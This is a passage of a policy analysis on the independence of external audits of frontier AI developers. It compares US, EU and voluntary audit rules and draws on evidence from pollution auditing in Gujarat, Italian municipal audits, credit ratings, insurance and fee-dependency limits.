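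Two linked bills would set rules for AI auditors. SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would create a commission to write standards for AI audits, with working groups to collect outside advice. The commission would also write procedures for suspending or removing auditors, taking into account misrepresentations in reports, poor documentation and conflicts of interest that impair independence. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would set up a register of auditors. SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 became law, and AB 1405 was waiting in the Senate Appropriations Committee on 1 July.

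Neither bill would require a developer to have an audit. The 2025 version of AB 1405 applied to audits that another state statute requires, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. California had no such statute, so the register would have had little use until legislators passed one. That version did include a protection that Illinois lacks. An auditor could not stop its own employees from disclosing violations or retaliate against them for doing so, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. This would help a junior auditor who watched a senior colleague weaken a finding to keep a client.

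The commission could itself become a target for capture. Two of its seven original seats would go to businesses that develop or deploy AI, and the governor would fill five of the seven. The youth-led advocacy group Encode objected to giving one branch of government so much influence, and McNerney agreed to let the leaders of each legislative chamber make one appointment. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Working groups might supply that expertise, but companies with a stake in the standards could afford to send the most people to them.

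Virginia is at an earlier stage. DLA Piper reports that a new law there, SB 384, directs officials to study the feasibility and effects of independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that a public body licenses or designates.

### Federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposes a similar licensing system. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations, set their conflict-of-interest rules, receive their findings and discipline those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to retain a verification organisation twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted materials, records and personnel.

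The draft would go further than Illinois by having auditors assess whether a developer's framework is adequate, not just whether the developer followed it. In the earlier example, the auditor could object that testing for hacking ability once a year was not enough.

On 23 July Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which is drawn from the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would set national standards for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors want uniform rules so that developers don't face different regulations in each state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

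The bill's prospects looked poor in the autumn. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Bipartisan Senate talks had also stalled by the end of that month, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

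A developer may comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois Act, but only if the state has designated that document. To qualify, the document must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires, or stricter. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal standard also violates Illinois law, so the state could enforce federal guidance that was not otherwise binding. Congress could still override these provisions by passing a law that expressly displaces state rules.

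### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote its main terms. Each company would adopt "robust internal controls" and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls were effective. A committee of the company's board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. The accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time".

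In December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan lists them:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum company standards for those controls |
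| 31 January 2027 | A compliance review by an independent committee of the board (a goal only) |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. This could work well if the auditors criticised the standards before the companies adopted them. It could also compromise the auditors, because a firm that helps design a control may be reluctant to call it inadequate later.

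None of these reported terms requires a company to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government. Only the board committee is guaranteed to see it. Even if every director on that committee is independent of management, a company could meet all five deadlines without anyone outside the company learning what the auditor found.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act. The European Commission can fine a developer for violating it, up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

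Developers that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for evaluators early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

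The second exception is understandable when so few people can do the work. But a developer could make its search for evaluators fail by offering a low fee or only ten days with the model. If it uses no outside evaluators, it has to explain why to the EU's AI Office, so officials can ask what it offered.

The developer chooses the evaluators, and the Code is vague about how much access they should get, though it is clearer about the regulator's access to information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories to the transparency chapter must keep documentation on each model for at least ten years after release and give the AI Office the latest version on request. An official could compare that documentation with an evaluator's report. The Illinois Act does not make this comparison easy.

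### Terms written by evaluators and developers

Evaluators have also written a voluntary standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. It can protect evaluators only if they turn down work that doesn't meet it, which is hard for a small organisation that needs the fee or early access to the next model. In its open letter on embedded evaluators, the Forum asks for more than these minimum conditions.

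*Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends third-party assessments only "where appropriate", to confirm safety claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. The Forum's member companies decide when an assessment is appropriate.

Anthropic has proposed stronger terms than its industry body has. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, quoted by the California committee, calls for a law requiring developers to engage a qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report and publish its own review, including its opinion on whether the public redactions were appropriate. It could not disclose confidential information, but it could criticise how the developer behaved during the review. An evaluator in Illinois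 has no guaranteed right to do either. The company also suggested that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding so that no evaluator depends on a single developer.

### How the requirements compare

The table applies the yes-or-no test of moderate independence to the arrangements that call for outside audits or evaluations. "Yes" means the developer keeps the power in question. The entries for the Great American AI Act are based on the California committee's summary of the draft.

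| Arrangement | Status | Pick an unapproved auditor | Dismiss it before it reports | Starve it of access unnoticed | Edit its conclusions | Silence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Not expressly forbidden | No, but it may redact |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | No | Unclear | Less easily, because auditors can question staff | Unclear | No |
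| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, linked to binding law | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Unclear | Partly, through confidentiality terms |
| AI Evaluator Forum's open letter | Proposal | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Only the federal draft would require a developer to choose an auditor that someone else has approved. Even under that draft, the developer could choose the most lenient licensed firm. No law or agreement in the table clearly protects an auditor from dismissal before it reports, and none addresses the risk that an auditor will be lenient in the hope of a contract for the following year.

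The Illinois Act sets a minimum, so a contract can fill most of these gaps. A developer subject to the Act could promise not to dismiss the auditor before the report is complete, let the auditor publish its own summary, and send the unredacted report to the attorney general. It could also agree to hire only from a list that an outside body maintains. None of this requires new legislation, but the developer has to agree to it.

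### Who supports audit rules, and why

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) called it rare for regulated companies to side with the legislators regulating them. Their support may well have been sincere, but the Act also suits them in some ways, since they write the frameworks that auditors will use as criteria, choose the auditors, and can easily afford the fees. A smaller company whose revenue has just passed $500 million would find the cost harder to bear.

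Other supporters of audits have interests of their own, as do Desai and the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, promotes independent verification organisations as a model for governing AI. An accountancy official would sit on California's commission, and a rule requiring formal audit credentials would favour accounting firms over the small groups that know most about testing models. Law firms that write about the Illinois Act also advise developers on complying with it.

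The arguments may be right despite these interests, and sellers of audits disagree about what matters. Evaluators tend to stress access and editorial control, while assurance companies stress accreditation. A designer should be most suspicious when a group claims that the qualification it already holds is the essential one.

The shortage of auditors may affect independence before the first Illinois audit. Latham & Watkins advises developers to identify auditors now and to write security protocols into their contracts well in advance. A developer that hires a firm by 31 December 2026 to satisfy the White House could keep the same firm for its first Illinois audit in 2028. By then the developer would have been paying the auditor for at least a year, under terms they negotiated when no law required the auditor to be independent.

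## Who appoints and who pays the auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor normally chooses the auditor, can dismiss it or decline to renew its contract, and pays its fee. A law or a contract can split these powers between different parties, which is often worth doing because each power gives the developer a different way to influence the audit. The developer can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, or threaten to dismiss one that has already found a problem. It can also set the fee too low for careful work, or withhold payment until it has read the draft.

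A developer can pressure an auditor as effectively by declining to renew a contract as by dismissing them. A ban on dismissing auditors before they report would not have helped the auditor who found the skipped safety test and worried about getting the next contract.

### Choices that stay with the developer

Managers who hold all three powers can hire the right specialists within days, but this arrangement leaves every channel of capture open. POGO's *Accounting’s Big Lie* criticises the same arrangement in financial auditing, where a big company may pay its auditor tens of millions of dollars a year indefinitely.

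Having a committee of independent directors appoint and pay the auditor is a partial remedy. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave such committees responsibility for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditors of listed companies. At an AI developer, this arrangement would prevent an executive who wants a model released by June from firing an auditor who objects. It would be less effective at protecting the public from the company, because the directors owe their duties to the company, which may gain from the release, and they may rely on the same executive to tell them which auditors are competent.

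A government-approved list stops a developer from hiring a friendly consultancy that knows nothing about AI. It also gives auditors something to lose, since the government can remove them from the list. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Connecticut has set up a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five private verification organisations. Their certificates would help a developer in court without fully shielding it. The developer could still choose the most lenient of the five, and the five would share an interest in keeping a sixth off the list.

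### The Gujarat experiment

Certifying auditors did not keep them honest in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996 its High Court required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. Auditors had to renew their state certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed before the experiment began that the audits were unreliable. Many people now propose similar rules for AI.

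Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of the plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The other 233, selected at random, entered a new system with four parts:

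1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants in the old system reported paying 24,000 on average, which for most of them was less than a proper audit cost.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20 percent of the readings again, typically ten days after the auditor.
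4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took measurements at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7 percent of plants as above the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Auditors had reported 73 percent of plants as just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. Many auditors had evidently made up readings that would pass without looking suspicious.

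Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39 percent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported less compliance at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

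About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The difference came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

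Honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time, but it did so less than 10 percent of the time for plants slightly over the limit.

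The experiment cannot show which of the four parts produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. With checks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors unable to afford the measurements.

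Two findings offer clues, but neither isolates the effect of appointment. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but no randomly chosen group went without the bonus that year, so something else may have caused part of the rise. In the old system, audit firms whose work the engineers had recently checked also reported more accurately.

Two competent AI auditors may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. An accuracy bonus would therefore suit a repeatable benchmark much better than a judgement about a developer's safety culture.

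Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor without input from the auditor or the regulator, and the plant pays a fixed fee. This comes close to moderate independence, since the audited company pays for the audit but cannot use the money to choose or reward an auditor.

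### Changing who appoints and leaving pay alone

Italy separated appointment from payment on a much larger scale. In practice, mayors had chosen the accountants who audited their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw, starting in December 2012. For each post, a computer draws three names, and the town must take the first who is eligible and willing. The rules on pay stayed the same. Each town switched when its auditor's three-year term ended, so researchers could compare towns that switched early with those that switched later.

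*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) found that the draw broke up close relationships between auditors and towns. The share of auditors living in the town they audited fell from 31 percent to under 1 percent, and the share serving a second term fell from 57 to 1 percent. Towns' net surpluses rose by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent, mainly because they collected more property tax. These effects came from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. They were stronger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still get a second, which suggests that the power to renew had mattered even though the fee had not changed.

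Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors’ Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses got worse. They think the new auditors stopped towns from making their accounts look better than they were. In central and southern Italy, the first digits of the figures in the accounts also moved closer to the pattern that unmanipulated numbers tend to follow. The two studies measured surpluses differently, with Vannutelli leaving out government transfers and interest payments. Vannutelli also excluded the five autonomous regions that Barone and colleagues used for comparison.

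One study counts rising surpluses as a success for random appointment while the other counts falling surpluses as a success, which remains a concern. Nobody measured the towns' finances independently, as the engineers did with Gujarat's chimneys, so it is hard to tell better management from more honest reporting. The evidence that random appointment cut ties between auditors and mayors is stronger than the evidence about its effect on budgets.

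The reform also proved politically fragile. In 2019 large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Drawing lots for AI auditors

Italy has more than 150,000 accountants authorised to work as auditors, but only a few organisations can audit frontier AI, so a random draw might have three or four names in it. If two are excluded because they already sell the developer other services, only one or two remain and the result is easy to guess. With so few auditors, the same auditor and developer will also soon be paired again.

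A simple draw could assign a hacking specialist to judge a biological weapons test. The organiser could hold a separate draw for each speciality, much as Italy requires auditors of larger towns to have more experience. Auditors' terms should probably also be longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits, where learning how the client works takes time and money.

South Korea has tried a compromise in financial auditing. A company may choose its auditor for six years, and then the regulator designates one for the next three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that designation was associated with better financial reporting. According to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, companies reply that the improvement came in the year before the designated auditor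 arrived, and that any change of auditor would have had the same effect. If they are right, an AI developer could get this benefit without a regulator by arranging a change of auditor in advance, because an auditor who knows that another auditor will soon go through the same files has more to fear from staying silent.

Designation can be expensive. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views* reports that the average audit fee for listed Korean companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, an increase that companies blame on the reform. A company can't bargain over the fee if it can't refuse the auditor. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee in advance, and an AI scheme that imposes an auditor on a developer should do the same.

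### What credit ratings show about payment

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The big agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit, where one would expect a conflict of interest to show.

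Two other studies, which Duflo and colleagues summarise, found similar patterns. One compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The other study examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities built from bundles of loans) and found that the team monitoring old ratings judged more accurately than the team dealing with clients. An AI audit firm could similarly separate the staff who win contracts from those who sign reports.

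Private ratings, which only selected investors see, may be even more generous. A 2024 paper from the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners suggested that they averaged 2.74 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than public ones. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* reports that the association retracted the paper after private capital groups and newer rating agencies objected. The retraction is one reason to treat the figure with caution, and another is that private and public ratings may cover different kinds of debt. But the companies that objected had a strong interest in having the paper withdrawn.

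A former Moody's employee named Kolchinsky, who believes the agency dismissed him for refusing to rate some of these securities, told Insurance Times that "you could never say 'no' to a deal". Moody's denied this but could not say how many such deals it had turned down in 2007.

In May 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have stopped issuers of structured securities from choosing the agency for a security's first rating. A board under the SEC would have assigned the agency, and issuers would still have paid for the rating. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors would mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC finished its study in 2012 and never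 introduced the system.

A smaller reform did go through in 2008, when Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment for their ratings. This stops an issuer from withholding the fee when it dislikes a rating, but the issuer can still take its next deal to another agency. An AI developer could pay the whole audit fee into an account held by a third party before the work begins. This arrangement would cost almost nothing and would protect the auditor from threats to withhold the fee.

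### A common fund

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that would select and pay the assessors. If it worked, an auditor would no longer depend on any one developer for its fee or its next assignment. Anthropic has also suggested pooled funding.

The fund's independence depends heavily on whether developers have to contribute. For example, a fund might need $7 million a year to pay for its own staff and six audits at $1 million each, and charge developers in proportion to revenue. A developer with 60 percent of the industry's revenue would pay $4.2 million. If contributions are voluntary, that developer can threaten to withdraw, which would leave the fund only $2.8 million, not enough for three audits. A compulsory levy, collected by a tax authority or regulator, removes the threat.

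Under a fund, developers that can no longer influence auditors one at a time may try to influence the board that chooses all of them. The Tech Policy Press proposal would have an independent non-profit run the fund with input from industry. Industry knows which tests are practical, so it should be able to comment on methods, but it should have no vote on which auditors get work. Developers could also lobby for a levy so low that the fund can afford only superficial audits.

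### Customers and donors

Customers have a better reason than the developer to want an accurate audit. A group of banks that plan to use a model could jointly hire an auditor, so the developer would no longer control the fee. But each bank would prefer to let the others pay, and the first to buy the report might share it with others. Such sharing is a common explanation of why credit rating agencies stopped relying on fees from investors once photocopiers became widespread.

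Customers can also want leniency. An insurer that buys bonds may have to hold less capital against those with high ratings, so it has little reason to complain about a generous rating. A bank that has already built its systems around a model might feel the same about a favourable safety audit. A bank also cares mainly about harm to itself, so it might pay to find out whether the model leaks customers' data, but probably not whether it helps strangers make weapons.

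Philanthropic funding takes the auditor's fee out of the developer's control and can pay for work that no customer wants. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported the launch of one non-profit in this field. But donors may hold shares in a developer or have firm views about which risks matter, and an auditor who wants another grant may become biased towards finding those risks. Grants also end, often just as a team has become good at its work.

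Even a well-funded charity needs the developer's permission to see the model. The European Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune. This helps a lot because extensive testing can be expensive, but a developer that grants free access as a favour can withdraw it. The contract should therefore specify how much access the evaluator gets and for how long.

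### Should insurers replace hired auditors?

An essay in AI Frontiers proposes replacing developer-hired verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. It accepts that private experts may understand AI better than legislators do, but objects that under the current proposals developers would typically select and pay those who certify them. An insurer risks its own capital on its assessment, because it must pay the claim if it overlooks a skipped safety test and the model later causes harm.

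Compulsory insurance addresses a weakness in liability law. A developer can lose no more than it owns, so it has little reason to worry about damage beyond the point of bankruptcy. Insurance premiums make it pay for some of that damage in advance, and they should be lower for a careful developer. An article from LawAI makes a comparison with fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that, while an insurer that covers most of the street benefits whenever a fire doesn't spread. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

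Insurance works best when claims are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to pay. Some AI harms may meet both conditions. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes lawsuits by seven families who allege that chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. An insurer facing many such cases could compare developers' safeguards and charge more where they are weak.

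Insurance gives a weaker incentive to prevent catastrophes, because the damage can far exceed the cover. A developer might have $1 billion of cover against a disaster that would cause $100 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save society an average of $100 million a year, but it would save the insurer only $1 million. Even an honest insurer would therefore offer a discount far too small to pay for the safeguard. Raising the required cover would help, but only up to the amount insurers could pay. A promise of government help after a disaster would make everyone less cautious again.

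*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* accepts that traditional insurance cannot handle extreme AI risks and proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds bring in more capital, but investors need someone to tell them how likely the disaster is. If the developer hires that person, the original conflict of interest returns.

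Insurers also lack data, since no AI catastrophe has ever produced a claim. Another LawAI article expresses doubt that insurers can model AI risks accurately or get developers to reduce them, and points out that they did little to reduce their clients' exposure to cyberattacks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed a good way to verify clients' claims about their security.

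An insurer that can't judge a risk may refuse to cover it. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If insurance were compulsory and every insurer refused to cover a model, that would amount to banning it, and governments would face heavy pressure to relax the rule.

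The proposal also leaves some of the old incentives in place. A developer would presumably choose its insurer, and an insurer that asked for too many tests could lose the account to a rival. Because the insurer pays only for legal liability, it would have little interest in harm that victims could not trace to a model. It would also have no particular reason to publish what it learns. It would still need people who can test models, so insurance would mostly change who hires the auditors rather than replace them. Insurance seems to be a good addition to audits for ordinary harms, but a poor substitute for them when the harm could be catastrophic.

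### Why a bounty can drive away good auditors

Governments or funds that pay auditors must also decide what to pay for. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to show how rewarding auditors for each violation they catch can fail.

In the model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good methods. A careful auditor, who does, catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, and a careless one never does. Careful work costs more than clients will pay, so a careful auditor loses 1 unit per company, while a careless one breaks even. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to cut corners. In the most interesting cases, they behave safely under a careful auditor and unsafely under a careless one.

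If the government offers a bounty of 1.2 units for each violation caught, the careful auditor earns no bounty, because it deters companies from committing violations and so has none to catch. Bova et al. instead recommend paying every auditor a flat 1.2 units and taking the money back from any auditor found to have missed a violation.

| Payment rule | Careful auditor, companies behave safely | Careless auditor, companies behave unsafely |
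|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each violation caught | −1 | 0 |
| Flat payment, returned if the auditor misses a violation | +0.2 | 0 |

The bounty makes careless auditing more profitable, so good auditors leave the market or stop investing. With the flat payment, careful auditing is worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds its extra cost of 1 unit.

The flat payment does worse if companies cut corners whatever the auditor does. Even the careful auditor then misses some violations and loses some payments, and its average result falls to about −0.57, compared with −0.28 under the bounty. A bounty above about 1.67 units would make careful work profitable in such a market. Bounties may therefore make sense for a short period when violations are common, but Bova et al. warn that auditors would stop improving their methods once companies began to follow the rules.

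The model depends on strong assumptions, including that someone discovers the violations auditors miss, since otherwise there is no reason to take money back, and that companies can tell good auditors from bad ones. The main version has 50 AI companies, and the benefits of paying auditors shrink when about ten dominate the market, which is closer to frontier AI. The model also leaves out capture, since its auditors are careless to save money, not to please a client. Gujarat's bonus avoided the problem with bounties in a different way, by rewarding accuracy whether the result was good or bad for the plant.

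### Two options in the running example

In the running example, reporting the skipped test put $2 million of future work at risk. The expected cost of reporting was $0.8 million, compared with $0.5 million for staying silent.

Suppose first that a common fund assigns auditors by lot and pays them a fixed fee. The developer can no longer withhold the next contract, though it may still complain to the fund. If complaints have a 5 percent chance of costing the auditor the same $2 million of work, an honest auditor's expected loss is only $0.1 million.

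Suppose instead that the developer's insurer appoints and pays the auditor. The insurer wants to know about the skipped test, but the developer could move to an insurer with a more lenient auditor. If the auditor has a 15 percent chance of losing the work by reporting the test, reporting it costs the auditor $0.3 million on average. The 15 percent is invented, like the earlier percentages.

| Who appoints and pays | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
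|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 40% × $2m = $0.8m | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | Silence |
| Common fund, by lot | 5% × $2m = $0.1m | $0.5m | Honesty |
| Developer's insurer | 15% × $2m = $0.3m | $0.5m | Honesty |
| Common fund under developers' influence | 10% × $10m = $1m | $0.5m | Silence |

The last row shows how a fund could go wrong. If all of the auditor's $5 million a year comes from the fund, its future work there is worth $10 million, or two years' fees, as before. If developers with seats on the fund's board had a 10 percent chance of removing a strict auditor, honesty would cost the auditor an expected $1 million, twice as much as silence. Any chance above 5 percent would make silence cheaper. A fund that pays for every audit therefore needs stronger protection from developers than any single auditor does, including fixed terms for board members and a rule that the fund must give public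 reasons for removing an auditor.

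## Limits on financial ties, other work and job moves

Even if a fund assigns auditors by lot and pays them a fixed fee, they can still own shares in the developer, sell it advice or hope to work there. Accounting regulators limit all of these ties, and an AI audit contract could include most of their rules. But the rules depend on a large supply of qualified people with no ties to the client, which frontier AI does not have.

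### Shares in the developer

An auditor who owns shares in a developer loses money if a bad report lowers the share price. Suppose a specialist on the audit team kept $2 million of shares from an earlier job at the developer, and an adverse finding would cut the price by 5 percent. Reporting it would cost the specialist $100,000, even if the audit firm owned no shares. The Illinois ban on financial interests may not cover the specialist, because it applies to the firm.

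UK accounting rules go further. *Key Changes to the Ethical Standard* (2023), from the UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), proposed that partners in an audit firm and people closely associated with them could not own shares in any company the firm audits. Other staff would face the same ban for companies they help to audit. Small holdings through a diversified fund would be allowed, which seems sensible. If an auditor has $200,000 in an index fund and 5 percent of the fund is in the developer, a 5 percent fall in the developer's shares costs the auditor $500.

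Many AI experts could not meet this standard, so Brundage and colleagues recommend a weaker one. The lead auditor could not directly own shares in the developer under audit and would have to disclose indirect holdings. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them. This keeps more experts available, but another team member's judgement sometimes matters more than the lead auditor's. If the specialist with $2 million of shares designs the only test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a lead auditor from another field may not notice that the test is too easy. It would be safer to bar shareholders from choosing tests, judging results or drafting findings, but let them explain to the team how the developer's systems work.

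Selling the shares is the simplest remedy, but former employees of a private developer may be unable to sell at short notice. The FRC proposals would let a person joining an audit firm temporarily keep shares that they had no power to sell, provided that they could not influence the company, did not work on its audit and did not work in the same part of the firm as the partner leading it. The firm would have to approve and record the delay. A large accounting firm can keep such a person away from the audit, but an evaluator with 20 employees probably has only one office, so the shareholder would work close to the lead auditor.

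Owning shares in a rival developer can also bias an auditor, by making them too harsh. The ban that Brundage and colleagues recommend does not cover these shares. Extending it to rivals would exclude many people who kept shares after leaving a developer, so whoever designs the rules might apply the wider ban only to the lead auditor and the person who reviews the final report.

### How much income may come from one client

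Limits on fee share are meant to ensure that an auditor can afford to lose any one client. The auditor in the running example earns $1 million of its $5 million revenue from one developer, a fee share of 20 percent. The table compares this share with the limits in three sets of accounting rules. The international rules come from *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) by the IESBA, a global ethics board for accountants. The European Union has its own regulation for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. *Fee dependency limits*, a helpsheet from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, explains the UK's 2019 standard.

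| Rules | Client | Limit | Above the limit | An auditor at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | Listed or otherwise of public interest | 15% | Consider an outside review from the second year; stop after the fifth | Could usually stay five years |
| International | Other | 30% | Consider an outside review after five years | Within the limit |
| European Union | Listed or otherwise of public interest | 15% | After three years, the client's audit committee may allow at most two more | Could stay about five years |
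| United Kingdom | Listed or otherwise of public interest | 10% | Resign if fees regularly exceed the limit | Could not stay |
| United Kingdom | Other | 15% | Resign if fees regularly exceed the limit | Could not stay, but a new firm gets up to two years |

The UK standard does not define "regularly", but ICAEW suggests that three years above the limit would count.

A $1 million fee is 15 percent of revenue for an auditor that earns about $6.7 million a year, and 10 percent for one that earns $10 million. The auditor in the example would have to earn another $1.7 million a year from other clients to reach 15 percent, or another $5 million to reach 10 percent.

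There may be too few frontier developers for an auditor to keep each client below 10 or 15 percent of its revenue. If its only clients are developers paying equal fees, it needs at least seven to stay under 15 percent and 11 to stay under 10 percent. Only six companies signed the White House accord. If all six hired the same auditor, each would provide 16.7 percent of its revenue, which exceeds both limits, and there would be no rival auditor to check its work. If three auditors split the six companies equally, each auditor would get half its revenue from each of its two clients.

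A cap can also make losing a client more dangerous, because a strict auditor that loses clients over its reports could then break a rule meant to protect its independence. For example, an auditor with eight equal clients earns 12.5 percent of its revenue from each. If two leave, the remaining six all exceed a 15 percent cap, and resigning from one of them raises the other five to 20 percent.

DeAngelo's argument gives a rough idea of how much the caps would help. In the running example, reporting the skipped safety test had an expected cost of $0.8 million. If the auditor stayed silent, it had a 5 percent chance of being discovered and losing two and a half years of fees from its other clients.

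| Fee share | Yearly fees from other clients | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
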